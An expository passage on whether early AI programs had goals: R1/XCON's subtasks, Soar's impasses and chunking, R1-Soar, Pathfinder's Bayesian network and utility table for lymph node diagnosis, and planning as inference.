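Suppose R1 has just placed a unibus adaptor in a cabinet. (The unibus is a shared connection for disk drives, printers and other devices.) The adaptor needs a power supply, and the order has none left, although it does include a suitable regulator. Working memory also contains an entry naming the current subtask, "assigning a power supply". The run then continues as follows:

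1. A rule matches because there is space for a power supply but no supply available. It adds one of the right voltage and frequency to the order.
2. Two rules now match. The ordinary one would put the supply in the cabinet. The other applies only to unibus adaptors with a regulator available, and would put in both parts. It is more specific, so it fires.
3. No power supplies remain to assign. The only rule that still matches has no condition except that this is the current subtask, and it marks the subtask as inactive.

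If the order had lacked a regulator, another rule would have added one.

McDermott calls the entry that names the subtask a context symbol. It contains a name, a mark showing whether the subtask is active, and a record of how recently it became active. Every rule for configuring the machine checks that its own subtask is the most recent active one, so on average only about eight rules are eligible at a time. Some rules start new subtasks, such as fixing a mismatch when R1 is checking voltages and finds two components that need different voltages.

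McDermott writes that R1 has essentially no knowledge of what defines its subtasks, and that their names are "bare symbols". This applies even to a name that sounds like a goal, such as "assigning a power supply". Nothing in working memory describes a cabinet with its power supply correctly installed, and the subtask ends when none of its other rules apply. R1 also has no simple test for a finished configuration, because the standard for success is spread across hundreds of rules. By Minsky's criterion, most of R1 has a weaker claim to having a goal than MYCIN, which tested each proposed prescription.

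In one subtask, unlike the others, R1 has explicit limits that an arrangement must satisfy and a ranking of the arrangements. Circuit boards work best in a particular sequence along the unibus, but that sequence may not fit in the space available. R1 tries the best sequence first, then one with minor departures from it, then any sequence that saves enough space. If all of these fail, it adds another box to the order and starts again. Like MYCIN's fixed order of drug combinations, the ranking is a value judgment made by the people who wrote the rules. They chose to accept a worse sequence before adding a box to the customer's order.

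### From 50 test orders to 80,000

McDermott began work on R1 in December 1978 with two manuals and five or six days of tuition from Digital's specialists. After four months he had fewer than 200 rules about configuration, and the program made many mistakes on complex orders. The specialists had assured him they had told him everything relevant. When they saw the output, they would "look at [him] strangely" and ask how R1 could have done that. They could usually explain the mistake at once, and McDermott would add a condition to the rule responsible or split it in two. By April 1980, R1 had 772 rules, 480 of them specifically about configuration.

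In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott's team corrected the rules, R1 configured all the orders correctly. It then processed more than 300 further orders, and the experts accepted all but nine of the results, or about 97 per cent. Digital's manufacturing division began using it regularly in January 1980, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university course page.

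R1 therefore did a difficult job well with almost no representation of the job's goal. An observer could still attribute a behavioural goal to it, and would often correctly predict that it would add a missing part. That prediction would fail in exceptional cases the specialists had forgotten to mention.

### Problem spaces and impasses

Soar also stores its long-term knowledge as rules, but it treats every task as a search. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) describe this as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and operators that change one state into another. In the eight puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty cell. The states are arrangements of the tiles, each operator slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell, and the goal is a particular arrangement.

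In Soar, all the rules that match fire together, and some of them add preferences, for instance that an operator is acceptable or better than another. Once the rules add nothing more, a fixed procedure uses these preferences to choose an operator. If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar has reached an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

Suppose the bottom row of the puzzle has a 7, an empty cell and a 5, with the 6 just above the empty cell. The finished row should be 7, 6, 5. Three moves are possible, and if no rule favours any of them, they tie. Soar creates a subgoal and records in it that the problem is a tie between these three moves. General-purpose rules that come with Soar then propose evaluating each move. If no rule can evaluate a move directly, Soar reaches another impasse and creates a further subgoal, in which it tries the move out in working memory.

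One scoring rule gives 1 point for moving a tile into its proper place, −1 for moving it out, and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 down scores 1, while moving the 7 or the 5 scores −1. Soar therefore adds a preference for moving the 6, which breaks the tie between the moves. It then drops the subgoals and moves the 6.

Before that happens, Soar saves the result of each subgoal as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces the result back to the facts that produced it, keeps those that existed before the subgoal, and makes them the new rule's conditions. Here the new rule gives 1 point to any move that puts a tile in its proper place. It works for every tile because the reasoning never used this tile's number, 6. The next time such a move is available, Soar can score it without creating a subgoal. On one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 states without chunking, 15 with chunking on, and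 10 when it then repeated the problem.

### Rebuilding R1

*R1-Soar* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1985) applied this method to configuring computers, using knowledge of the task taken from R1's rules. The first version covered about 16 per cent of what R1 did, and a later one about 25 per cent. By then R1 had grown to about 3,300 rules and 321 subtasks. The rebuilt part included R1's most complicated work, which was putting circuit boards into racks of slots called backplanes and the backplanes into boxes. *R1 domain* (1988), which describes the same task for another program, lists limits on power, space and cabling among the constraints.

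At first the researchers gave R1-Soar the operators, the desired states and the constraints, but no rules specific to configuration about which operator to prefer. They then added some of these search-control rules by hand, and separately tested the effect of chunking. Laird and colleagues report the results for one small configuration task, measured in decision cycles:

| Search-control rules added by hand | Cycles without chunking | Cycles with chunking on | Rules learned | Cycles when repeating the task |
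|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

R1-Soar could do the task without any search-control rules, but it took about 29 minutes. Adding ten rules reduced this to two and a half minutes, and it surprised the researchers that they needed so few. R1 needed the right rule at almost every step, whereas R1-Soar could search when a search-control rule was missing.

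The fall to seven cycles came when the program repeated a task it had just completed, so a later test with 15 orders gives a better idea of what chunking achieved. After two rounds of learning, R1-Soar needed 84 per cent fewer cycles for those same orders. But learning from one order had only a small effect on others, and sometimes it made them slower, because a rule that was too general sent the search in the wrong direction. Laird and colleagues attribute some of this to hand-written rules that tested for exact numbers when a comparison would have been enough.

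The comparison also leaves out most of R1's task. R1-Soar's builders thought extending it to the whole task would be straightforward, but they did not do so. The larger version of R1-Soar took about 1.5 times as long as R1, after an adjustment for differences in the underlying software.

### Where the subgoals came from

Programmers named every subtask in R1 and wrote the rules for starting it. They shaped R1-Soar's subgoals less directly, by designing the problem spaces and operators by hand. The larger version had nine problem spaces and 34 operators, and Soar recognises only four kinds of impasse. But Soar itself created subgoals such as "decide which of these two operators to apply to this half-filled backplane" when its rules did not settle the choice.

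MYCIN's subgoals were all to find the value of some parameter. Soar can create a subgoal to resolve a difficulty in its own decision-making, and then another if it has difficulty resolving the first. It also compares operators by working out what they would lead to, so expected results guide its choices much more directly than in MYCIN.

In Laird and colleagues' own example, the first goal is already in place at the start, and a hand-written rule describes the arrangement of tiles that would satisfy it. This conflicts with their statement that all goals in Soar arise from impasses. The researchers likewise gave R1-Soar the task of configuring an order. Every subgoal was a means to completing that task, and Soar deleted it when its impasse was over or when a change higher in the goal hierarchy made it irrelevant. Each subgoal was tied to one particular difficulty, unlike the all-purpose drives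 that Omohundro expects in advanced systems.

R1-Soar thus shows that a program made of rules can generate goals that nobody specified individually, but not that it can acquire a final goal of its own. Soar's builders said it still could not acquire new tasks automatically.

### Is a goal in memory only a label?

A sceptic could reply that Soar has no goals, only data that programmers call goals. Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) made a more general version of this complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he criticises researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He suggests they use a name like "G0034" instead and see whether they can still convince anyone that the part does what the old name implied.

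R1's subtasks do badly on this test. If someone replaced "assigning a power supply" with "G0034" in every rule, R1 would produce the same configurations. A reader who looked only at the entry in working memory would find a switch that makes a few rules eligible to run.

The argument for calling a Soar subgoal such as G2 a goal has to rest on what it does, because a name alone isn't evidence. The record of G2 contains the unresolved choice and the options being considered. It leads Soar to open a new problem space and search there. Soar keeps checking whether the impasse is over, stops work on the subgoal as soon as it is, and returns to the choice that caused it. If someone deleted the record halfway through, this search would stop. On this view, G2 is a goal because it plays the causal role of one.

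However, ordinary software does something similar when it calls a subroutine. The computer stores the place to return to, and few people would call that a goal. But an ordinary subroutine finishes when it reaches the end of its instructions, while a Soar subgoal finishes when the impasse is resolved, however that happens. Soar might choose a move because it leads to the solution, or because the alternatives turn out to be worse. This makes the subgoal a represented goal in a stronger sense than R1's subtasks, although the only outcome it specifies is that Soar makes a choice.

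The reply would not persuade Searle, who would say that the symbols in R1-Soar are about backplanes only because engineers interpret them that way.

### Soar today

Soar is still in use. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes version 9.6, which has added reinforcement learning, memories for facts and past events, and a visual system. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that impasses and chunking remain central to the design. The structure that Soar creates at an impasse is now usually called a substate. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), a Soar agent still starts with a single top state, and all its contact with the outside world goes through that state.

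*NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn descriptions in ordinary English into Soar rules, so a programmer no longer has to write them. When a person describes the task and a model writes the rule that represents it, it is harder to trace who chose the details of the goal.

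## Pathfinder: a Bayesian network with a separate table of values

Pathfinder was an expert system that helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983. David Heckerman, a Stanford student of medicine and computer science, developed its Bayesian network, and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani supplied most of the medical knowledge. Unlike MYCIN, whose certainty factors combined how likely an infection was with how much it mattered, Pathfinder kept its probabilities and utilities in separate tables. We can therefore ask whether it had a goal with the utilities, and whether it would still have one without them.

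### What the arrows assert

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman explains Bayesian networks with a story about Mr Holmes. His neighbour Dr Watson, a practical joker, phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, may report the same thing. Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and that the radio would surely mention one.

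The story has six yes-or-no variables. Arrows run from Burglary and Earthquake to Alarm, from Alarm to each neighbour's call, and from Earthquake to Newscast. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values, of which there are 64 here. The network encodes all 64 as a product, in which each variable contributes its probability given its parents:

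P(B, E, A, N, W, G) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(N | E) × P(W | A) × P(G | A)

The general formula has the same form for any number of variables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Holmes needs only 12 numbers: one each for Burglary and Earthquake, four for Alarm (one for each combination of its two causes), and two for each of the other three variables. Multiplying Heckerman's figures gives the probability that a burglar sets off the alarm, both neighbours phone, and there is neither an earthquake nor a report of one: 0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9998, or about 3 in 100,000.

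The saving comes from the arrows that Holmes leaves out. The missing arrow from Burglary to Watson's call means that once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, learning whether there was a burglary would not change his probability that Watson phones. Statisticians call this conditional independence. A burglary still affects whether Watson phones, because it makes the alarm more likely to sound, and the alarm makes him more likely to phone. The independence is a claim about the world, and it can be wrong. If Watson would also phone on seeing a broken window, the network needs another arrow.

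### From a feature back to a disease

The arrows in a medical network usually run from diseases to the features they cause, but a pathologist must reason from the features to the disease. Suppose a lymph node shows either mononucleosis, a benign infection, or Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that can resemble it. In this invented example, the probability of Hodgkin's disease is 0.1 and that of mononucleosis is 0.9. The pathologist sees a feature that appears in 60 per cent of Hodgkin's cases and 5 per cent of mononucleosis cases. Bayes' theorem applies as it did to infection and fever. Hodgkin's disease and the feature occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06, and mononucleosis and the feature with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, for a total of 0.105. The probability of Hodgkin's disease rises from 0.1 to 0.06/0.105, or about 0.57. If the pathologist had looked for the feature and not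 found it, the probability would have fallen to 0.04/0.895, or about 0.045.

A larger network works in the same way. The program multiplies the numbers for each combination that fits the evidence, adds up the products for the combinations in which the hypothesis is true, and divides by the sum of all the products. Practical programs use the missing arrows to avoid listing every combination. Even so, no known exact method is fast for every network.

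For a single hypothesis, the calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of Hodgkin's disease were 1 to 9. The feature is 12 times as common in Hodgkin's disease as in mononucleosis, so the odds become 12 to 9, which is the same probability of 0.57 as before. The factor of 12 is called the likelihood ratio, and it proved to be the key to understanding certainty factors.

### Why the builders chose probability over certainty factors

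The first version of Pathfinder used if-then rules and took no account of uncertainty. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) write in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* that certainty factors might have fixed that. But the program also followed a fixed route through the rules, and it frustrated Nathwani by asking questions that had no bearing on the diseases still under consideration.

The team then tried the Dempster–Shafer theory, another method of combining evidence, and Nathwani was satisfied with the results. Out of curiosity, they also programmed a simple probabilistic calculation, which assumed that features were independent once the disease was known. They switched to it without telling him, and after several cases he exclaimed that the program had become significantly more accurate. A later formal study found that the simple calculation agreed more closely with Nathwani than Dempster–Shafer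 or certainty factors did.

This was surprising because the team knew the independence assumption was false, and researchers had adopted certainty factors partly to avoid making it. Heckerman had meanwhile found an explanation. In *Heckerthoughts* (2023), he recalls listening to Shortliffe teach the certainty-factor model in early 1985 and wondering whether the factors were really probabilities. He tried out a formula that night.

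In the version of Heckerman's formula that fits MYCIN's later arithmetic exactly, a positive certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio. The feature with a ratio of 12 would have a factor of about 0.92. When MYCIN combined two positive factors X and Y, the remaining doubt was (1 − X)(1 − Y). This equals 1/λ₁ × 1/λ₂, so the program was in effect multiplying likelihood ratios. That is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* proves that combining the factors this way requires this assumption, which certainty factors had concealed.

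The assumption is even less realistic than the one in the simple calculation when there are three or more competing hypotheses, and Pathfinder had to choose among more than 60 diseases. Heckerman and Horvitz give an example with three jars of jelly beans in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. One jar holds a black bean and a white one, another holds two white beans, and the third holds two black beans. You pick a jar at random, draw a bean, put it back and draw again from the same jar. If your first bean is black, the probability that you have the mixed jar is still one in three, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a factor of 0. But if you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that you have the mixed jar, so the factor should be 1. A rule can have only one factor, so it can't be right in both cases.

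A rule-based system for Mr Holmes would have a similar problem. It might include the rule "if the alarm sounded, there was a burglary". On Heckerman's figures, calls from both neighbours raise the probability that the alarm sounded to 17 per cent, and the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to 0.16 per cent. The radio then reports an earthquake. This raises the probability that the alarm sounded to 73 per cent, but lowers the probability of a burglary to 0.06 per cent, because the earthquake would account for the alarm. The rule would wrongly make a burglary seem more likely, because it treats any increase in belief about the alarm as evidence of one. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't help, because news of an earthquake should make no difference to the probability of a burglary if nobody has phoned. The builders would need a separate rule for every combination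 of observations.

Rules also require experts to estimate how strongly a finding suggests a disease, which depends partly on how common that disease and the alternatives are. Physicians find it easier to estimate how often a disease produces a finding. In a Bayesian network they can give that estimate instead, and the program uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely the disease is given the finding.

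Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, report a comparison in which certainty factors responded to evidence half as strongly as they should have, and in a quarter of cases moved in the wrong direction. They add that MYCIN's own task tolerated such errors, as Clancey and Cooper's rounding test had suggested. So none of this shows that MYCIN prescribed badly. Diagnosing lymph node diseases leaves less room for error, because different diseases can look alike and need very different treatment.

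### Building the network

A general pathologist examines tissue from every part of the body and may see few difficult lymph nodes. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma in which specialists had to change as many as 65 per cent of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. The researchers hoped that Pathfinder would narrow the gap between general pathologists and specialists.

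The program covered more than 60 diseases, including 25 benign ones, and more than 130 features. Most of the features were visible under a microscope, and the rest came from the patient's history and laboratory tests. Four specialists first had to agree on what the features meant. One called a type of cell "rare" if there were one to five in a given area, while another allowed up to ten. When they couldn't agree on a definition, Nathwani decided.

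The network has a single disease variable whose possible values are the different diseases, so the program assumes that a patient has exactly one of them. This is reasonable because two diseases in the same patient almost always affect different lymph nodes or different parts of a node. Arrows run from the disease to the features and, unlike in the simple version, between some of the features. For example, with certain diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that nearby channels in the node have been destroyed.

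The full network needed 74,854 probabilities, some as small as one in a million. Measuring them all by experiment would have taken far too long, so most had to come from Nathwani's judgment. Heckerman devised two methods to reduce his work. In the first, Nathwani compared two similar diseases at a time and drew a small network of the features that distinguish them. Software then merged the small networks into one. In the second, he grouped together the diseases that a feature does not help to distinguish and gave one set of probabilities for the whole group. The program could then calculate 61,118 of the probabilities, which left 13,736 for Nathwani to assess.

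*Toward Normative Expert Systems* shows how a pathologist would use Pathfinder. In one consultation, the pathologist reports that follicles fill more than 90 per cent of the tissue, lie back to back and show a marked polarity. Pathfinder lists the possible diseases in order of probability. The pathologist asks what to look for next, and the program recommends checking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. These are prominent, and the only disease left on the list is an early phase of AIDS.

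### The evaluation on 53 cases

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compares the full network, Pathfinder 2, with Pathfinder 1, which assumed that features were independent given the disease. The 53 cases were probably difficult, because other pathologists had referred them to Nathwani. A pathologist who had recently trained with him looked at the slides and entered the features she saw into both versions.

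Nathwani then saw the list of features and the two sets of probabilities, unlabeled and in random order. He rated each set from 0 to 10 for how accurately it reflected his own beliefs. The full network averaged 8.94 and the simpler version 7.99, and the difference was significant at the 0.007 level.

In the second phase, the researchers looked for the causes of the large differences. The full network scored at least 1.5 points higher in 12 cases and lower in three. The connections between features helped in eight of the 12, but the pathologist had observed features that depended on each other in only three of those. In the other five, the connections helped because Nathwani had given better probabilities. He found it easier to judge the colour of certain cells when he could first specify what kind of cells they were.

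The third phase measured the loss in expected utility, because a difference of one point on a ten-point scale doesn't show whether patients would benefit. For each case, Nathwani gave his own probabilities for the diseases, based on the same list of features. The researchers found the best diagnosis under his probabilities and the best under Pathfinder's. They then calculated how much worse off a patient would be, on average, with Pathfinder's diagnosis than with his. They expressed the loss in micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of death.

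| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the system | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert assessed | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Approximate hours to build | 48 | 85 |
| Average expert rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases in which the best diagnosis matched the expert's | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss in expected utility (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |

Heckerman and Nathwani valued the improvement at about $6,000 per case, so the extra 40 hours of work would pay for themselves after three cases. But the difference was significant only at the 0.08 level. The loss was zero whenever the diagnoses matched, so only six cases added to the average loss for Pathfinder 1, and only three to the average for Pathfinder 2.

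The study also relied heavily on Nathwani, who supplied the probabilities in both versions, rated the output, set the standard for comparison and provided the utilities. The researchers did not use the patients' true diseases as the standard because, in a separate study, non-specialists' mistakes in recognising features had been large enough to hide any difference between the versions. The results are good evidence that the full network reproduced Nathwani's reasoning better than the simple one did, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that Pathfinder was at least as accurate as its expert, because the design treated his judgment as correct.

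### A utility for every possible mistake

To calculate those losses, the researchers needed to know how bad each mistake would be. Pathfinder stored a utility for every pairing of the disease a patient has with the disease the pathologist diagnoses. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease means a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis is often fatal.

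The expected utility of a diagnosis is a weighted average, like the physicians' averages in the antibiotic example:

EU(stated diagnosis) = sum over diseases of P(disease) × U(disease, stated diagnosis)

Suppose two patients each have a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. Both score the outcomes from 0 to 100 (again with invented numbers), giving 100 to correctly diagnosed mononucleosis, 90 to correctly diagnosed Hodgkin's disease, and 0 to missed Hodgkin's disease. They differ on a false alarm, in which a patient with mononucleosis is treated for cancer. The first patient dreads untreated cancer far more than chemotherapy and scores a false alarm at 92. The second wants children and knows that the treatment is likely to cause sterility, so she scores it at 80.

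| | States mononucleosis | States Hodgkin's disease |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm scored at 92 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 90 = 91.8 |
| False alarm scored at 80 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 90 = 81 |

The best diagnosis is Hodgkin's disease for the first patient and mononucleosis for the second, even though they agree on every probability and on the value of every other outcome.

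Pathfinder's builders therefore had to decide whose utilities to use. They argued that a pathologist only provides information, so the utilities should reflect the patient's preferences. But questioning every patient would have taken too long and cost too much, so they questioned Nathwani, who knew the consequences of the various mistakes.

Nathwani's own preferences differed from a typical patient's. Specialists like to distinguish diseases with identical treatments, because this helps research and may benefit future patients. They also find mistakes embarrassing and worry about lawsuits. To set these concerns aside, Nathwani imagined that he had each disease himself.

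For serious outcomes, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and gave the highest risk of death he would accept. For minor ones, he said how much he would pay to avoid them. The researchers used his answers to other questions to convert dollars into risks of death, at $20 per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death). For example, if he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that outcome was as bad as a 5-in-a-million chance of death, which gave it a utility of 0.999995. The team avoided most of the 3,600 or so judgments by grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook and breaking many outcomes into parts, but the work still took about 60 hours.

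Nathwani imagined being a patient rather than asking patients. A poorer patient might have named smaller sums, and a younger one might have cared more about sterility. Leaving out the interests of future patients was also a value judgment, and MYCIN's team had made the opposite one when they held back gentamicin to slow the spread of resistance. But Pathfinder's table at least makes such judgments visible, and someone could replace Nathwani's numbers without changing any probabilities.

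### What to look for next

The builders did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis, because they had found that its choice could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's. They also hoped that pathologists would start reporting probabilities to the doctors treating the patient, instead of just naming a disease, so that everyone involved, including the patient, could discuss what to do.

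The program did recommend which features to look for. It calculated the value of information, which is how much an observation would be expected to improve the decision. Take the patient who scores a false alarm at 80, and suppose that the pathologist has not yet looked for the feature found in 60 per cent of Hodgkin's cases and 5 per cent of mononucleosis cases. Without looking, the best diagnosis is mononucleosis, with an expected utility of 90. There are two possible results:

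- The feature is present, with probability 0.105. Hodgkin's disease now has a probability of 0.57 and becomes the best diagnosis. Its expected utility is 85.7, while mononucleosis has only 42.9, so changing the diagnosis gains about 42.9.
- The feature is absent, with probability 0.895. Mononucleosis is still the best diagnosis, so there is no gain.

The value of looking is 0.105 × 42.9, or about 4.5. Pathfinder subtracted the cost of observing each feature from the value of observing it, then recommended the feature with the highest net value. If no feature was worth its cost, it suggested stopping.

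For the patient who scores a false alarm at 92, the calculation starts from the opposite diagnosis. Seeing the feature would not change that diagnosis, but finding it absent would change the best diagnosis to mononucleosis, and looking is worth about 3.2. So both patients should want the pathologist to look. The best diagnosis now differs between them, but after looking it would be the same for both, whatever the result.

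Pathfinder's builders found something similar in an informal study. They replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude scale that scored a diagnosis 1 if it correctly classed the disease as benign or malignant and 0 if it did not. The program's recommendations about what to look for were often much the same. They cited this to justify using one person's utilities for every patient. The evidence is fairly weak, since they published no figures, and even the crude scale contains the value judgment that confusing one cancer with another does no harm.

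Pathfinder also simplified the calculation by assuming that the pathologist would make one more observation and then a diagnosis. A full analysis would compare every possible plan, such as looking for one feature and then choosing the next according to the result, but the number of plans grows too quickly. The simplification meant that Pathfinder could overlook two features that were useful only in combination. An earlier program for heart disease had lost little accuracy by making the same assumption, but the team had not run the same test on Pathfinder.

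### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram shows probabilities, decisions and values in one graph. Ovals represent uncertain variables, rectangles represent decisions, and a diamond represents the utility. An arrow from an oval to a rectangle means that the decision maker will know that variable's state when choosing. For Pathfinder's problem, the disease and the features would be ovals and the stated diagnosis would be a rectangle. Arrows would run from the disease and the diagnosis to the diamond. Removing the rectangle and the diamond would leave a Bayesian network.

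Henrion and colleagues describe an experiment comparing this approach with rules, in which Max Henrion and Daniel Cooley built two systems to advise on root diseases in apple trees. The rule-based system recommended a fungicide if there was reason to suspect a fungal infection. The influence diagram used the probability of infection, the cost of the treatment and the value of a healthy tree to calculate whether treatment was worthwhile. In one case, it showed that treatment was barely worthwhile. This surprised the expert, but he changed his mind after going through the analysis.

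The team had adjusted the rule-based system to match the expert's opinions as closely as possible, so it would have been more likely to preserve his mistake. Keeping values separate helps here, but only if the expert trusts his individual estimates more than his overall judgment. Someone who is sure that a tree needs treatment could reasonably conclude that the diagram leaves something out.

### A current network without utilities

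Doctors still work with Bayesian networks that leave the utilities to people. ENDORISK estimates the risk that cancer of the womb lining has spread to the lymph nodes, using biopsy results and other information available before surgery. It works even when some of the results are missing. Lombaers, Vrede and colleagues (2025) interviewed 41 Dutch healthcare providers about using it for *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis*, and were preparing a study of its use in clinics.

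Much of the discussion was about the risk at which a surgeon should examine or remove lymph nodes. Many participants favoured a cut-off of 10 per cent, while some wanted no fixed figure because patients differ in age, health and wishes. For cervical cancer, doctors often use 1 per cent. The right cut-off cannot be found from the network, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is judged to be. Someone who operates only above a risk of 10 per cent in effect treats a missed metastasis as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the ratio is 99 to one. As with Pathfinder, two patients with the same risk could reasonably make different choices.

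### Pathfinder with and without its utilities

Without the utilities, nothing in Pathfinder specifies an outcome to bring about. The network contains a probability that a patient has Hodgkin's disease, but nothing that rates this as better or worse than mononucleosis. A query determines which probability the program calculates, much as MYCIN had blanks to fill in. But the user chooses the query, and the same tables can answer many others, such as how likely a feature is given a disease, or a disease given a feature.

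The bare network's output also doesn't depend on any result expected from it. The network may give a high probability that a patient has cancer, but it contains no estimate of what will happen when a doctor reads that number. It doesn't persist toward an outcome either, because new evidence can move its probabilities in any direction and no direction counts as progress. Nobody gave it an outcome to reach, although Nathwani and his colleagues decided which diseases to include and what "rare" meant. A user could still get actions from such a network by asking which action makes success most likely, but the user would have to define success.

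Adding the utilities changes the answers. The table ranks every combination of true and stated disease, and the program uses this ranking in choosing what to recommend. Pathfinder meets Minsky's requirement more clearly than MYCIN did, because the outcomes it ranks include what happens to the patient, not just whether a prescription is acceptable. The table only summarizes these effects, though. For example, a utility of 0.999995 reflects Nathwani's dislike of taking antibiotics, but nothing in the program represents what it is like to take them.

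Pathfinder also chooses which observations to recommend by predicting their results. Before it recommends looking for a feature, it calculates how each possible finding would change the diagnosis and how much better off the patient would then be. R1-Soar also compared possible steps by their results but, unlike Pathfinder, did not weight those results by their probabilities. Pathfinder's calculation assumes that the diagnosis will lead to the usual treatment, and the program cannot find out whether it did.

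Pathfinder is modestly persistent. If the pathologist ignores a recommendation and reports something else, the program recalculates and can suggest another feature using the same utilities. But it makes suggestions only when asked and does nothing to keep a consultation going.

An observer could predict Pathfinder's recommendations well by supposing that it wanted to protect a patient with Nathwani's preferences. If someone reversed the table so that the worst mistakes scored highest, the probabilities would stay the same, but the program would look for the features most useful for making those mistakes. The utilities are final within the program, because it does not treat them as a means to anything else. But Nathwani supplied them, on behalf of patients whom the builders did not consult, and the program would use anyone else's numbers in the same way.

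## Using a Bayesian network to choose actions

A Bayesian network contains only probabilities, but people can still use one to choose actions. They enter a good outcome as if it had already happened, then calculate which action probably preceded it. This method needs no separate table of utilities like Pathfinder's, although someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

### Turning utilities into probabilities

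Greg Cooper, who had helped to test how much MYCIN's exact certainty factors mattered, worked out part of this method in the 1980s. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, wanted to solve influence diagrams, which include decisions and utilities, with software that could handle only probabilities. He replaced the utility with a yes-or-no variable, which we can call Success. The best possible outcome has a success probability of 1, the worst has 0, and the rest fall in proportion:

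P(success | outcome) = (value of outcome − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In Cooper's worked example, which he suggests reading as a medical one, a finding raises the probability of a disease from 0.4 to 0.62. There are two possible treatments:

| | Value if disease present | Value if absent | P(success) if present | P(success) if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
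| Treatment 2 | −3 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The program enters one treatment at a time and calculates the probability of success. This is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.51, for treatment 1 and about 0.38 for treatment 2, so treatment 1 is better. Reversing the scaling gives 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1, the expected value an influence diagram would give.

These success probabilities are rescaled values, not measures of how often anything happens. The 0.7 is a value of 4 on a scale from −3 to 7. Unlike the value judgments in MYCIN's certainty factors, Cooper's are all in one table, and anyone can convert the probabilities back to the original values.

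Cooper's program still had to try each treatment and compare the results. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, entered Success as if someone had observed it, and asked for the probability of each action. They acknowledged that choosing the likeliest action given the best outcome may seem surprising, but proved that it also has the highest expected utility if all the actions start out equally likely. This follows from Bayes' theorem:

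P(action | success) = P(success | action) × P(action) / P(success)

P(success) is the same for every action, and so is P(action) if all the actions start out equally probable. In that case, the action with the highest probability given success is the one that makes success most likely. In Cooper's example, the probability given success is 0.57 for treatment 1 and 0.43 for treatment 2.

### Planning as inference

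Researchers call this approach planning as inference. Suppose a hospital robot can take a blood sample to a ward by the corridor or by the lift. It arrives on time with probability 0.8 by the corridor and 0.2 by the lift, and the network initially gives each route a probability of 0.5. Someone enters "on time" as evidence:

P(corridor | on time) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If a saboteur wants the sample to be late and enters "late" instead, the probability of the corridor falls to 0.2 and that of the lift rises to 0.8. The recommendation reverses, although the numbers stored in the network have not changed.

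The goal is therefore in the choice of evidence. The robot hasn't left yet, so nobody has observed the on-time arrival that is entered as evidence. If a nurse found the sample on the ward on time and wondered which way the robot had come, they would enter the same evidence and get the same 0.8, without planning anything. The calculation becomes a plan only when someone enters an outcome because they want it and uses the answer to control the robot.

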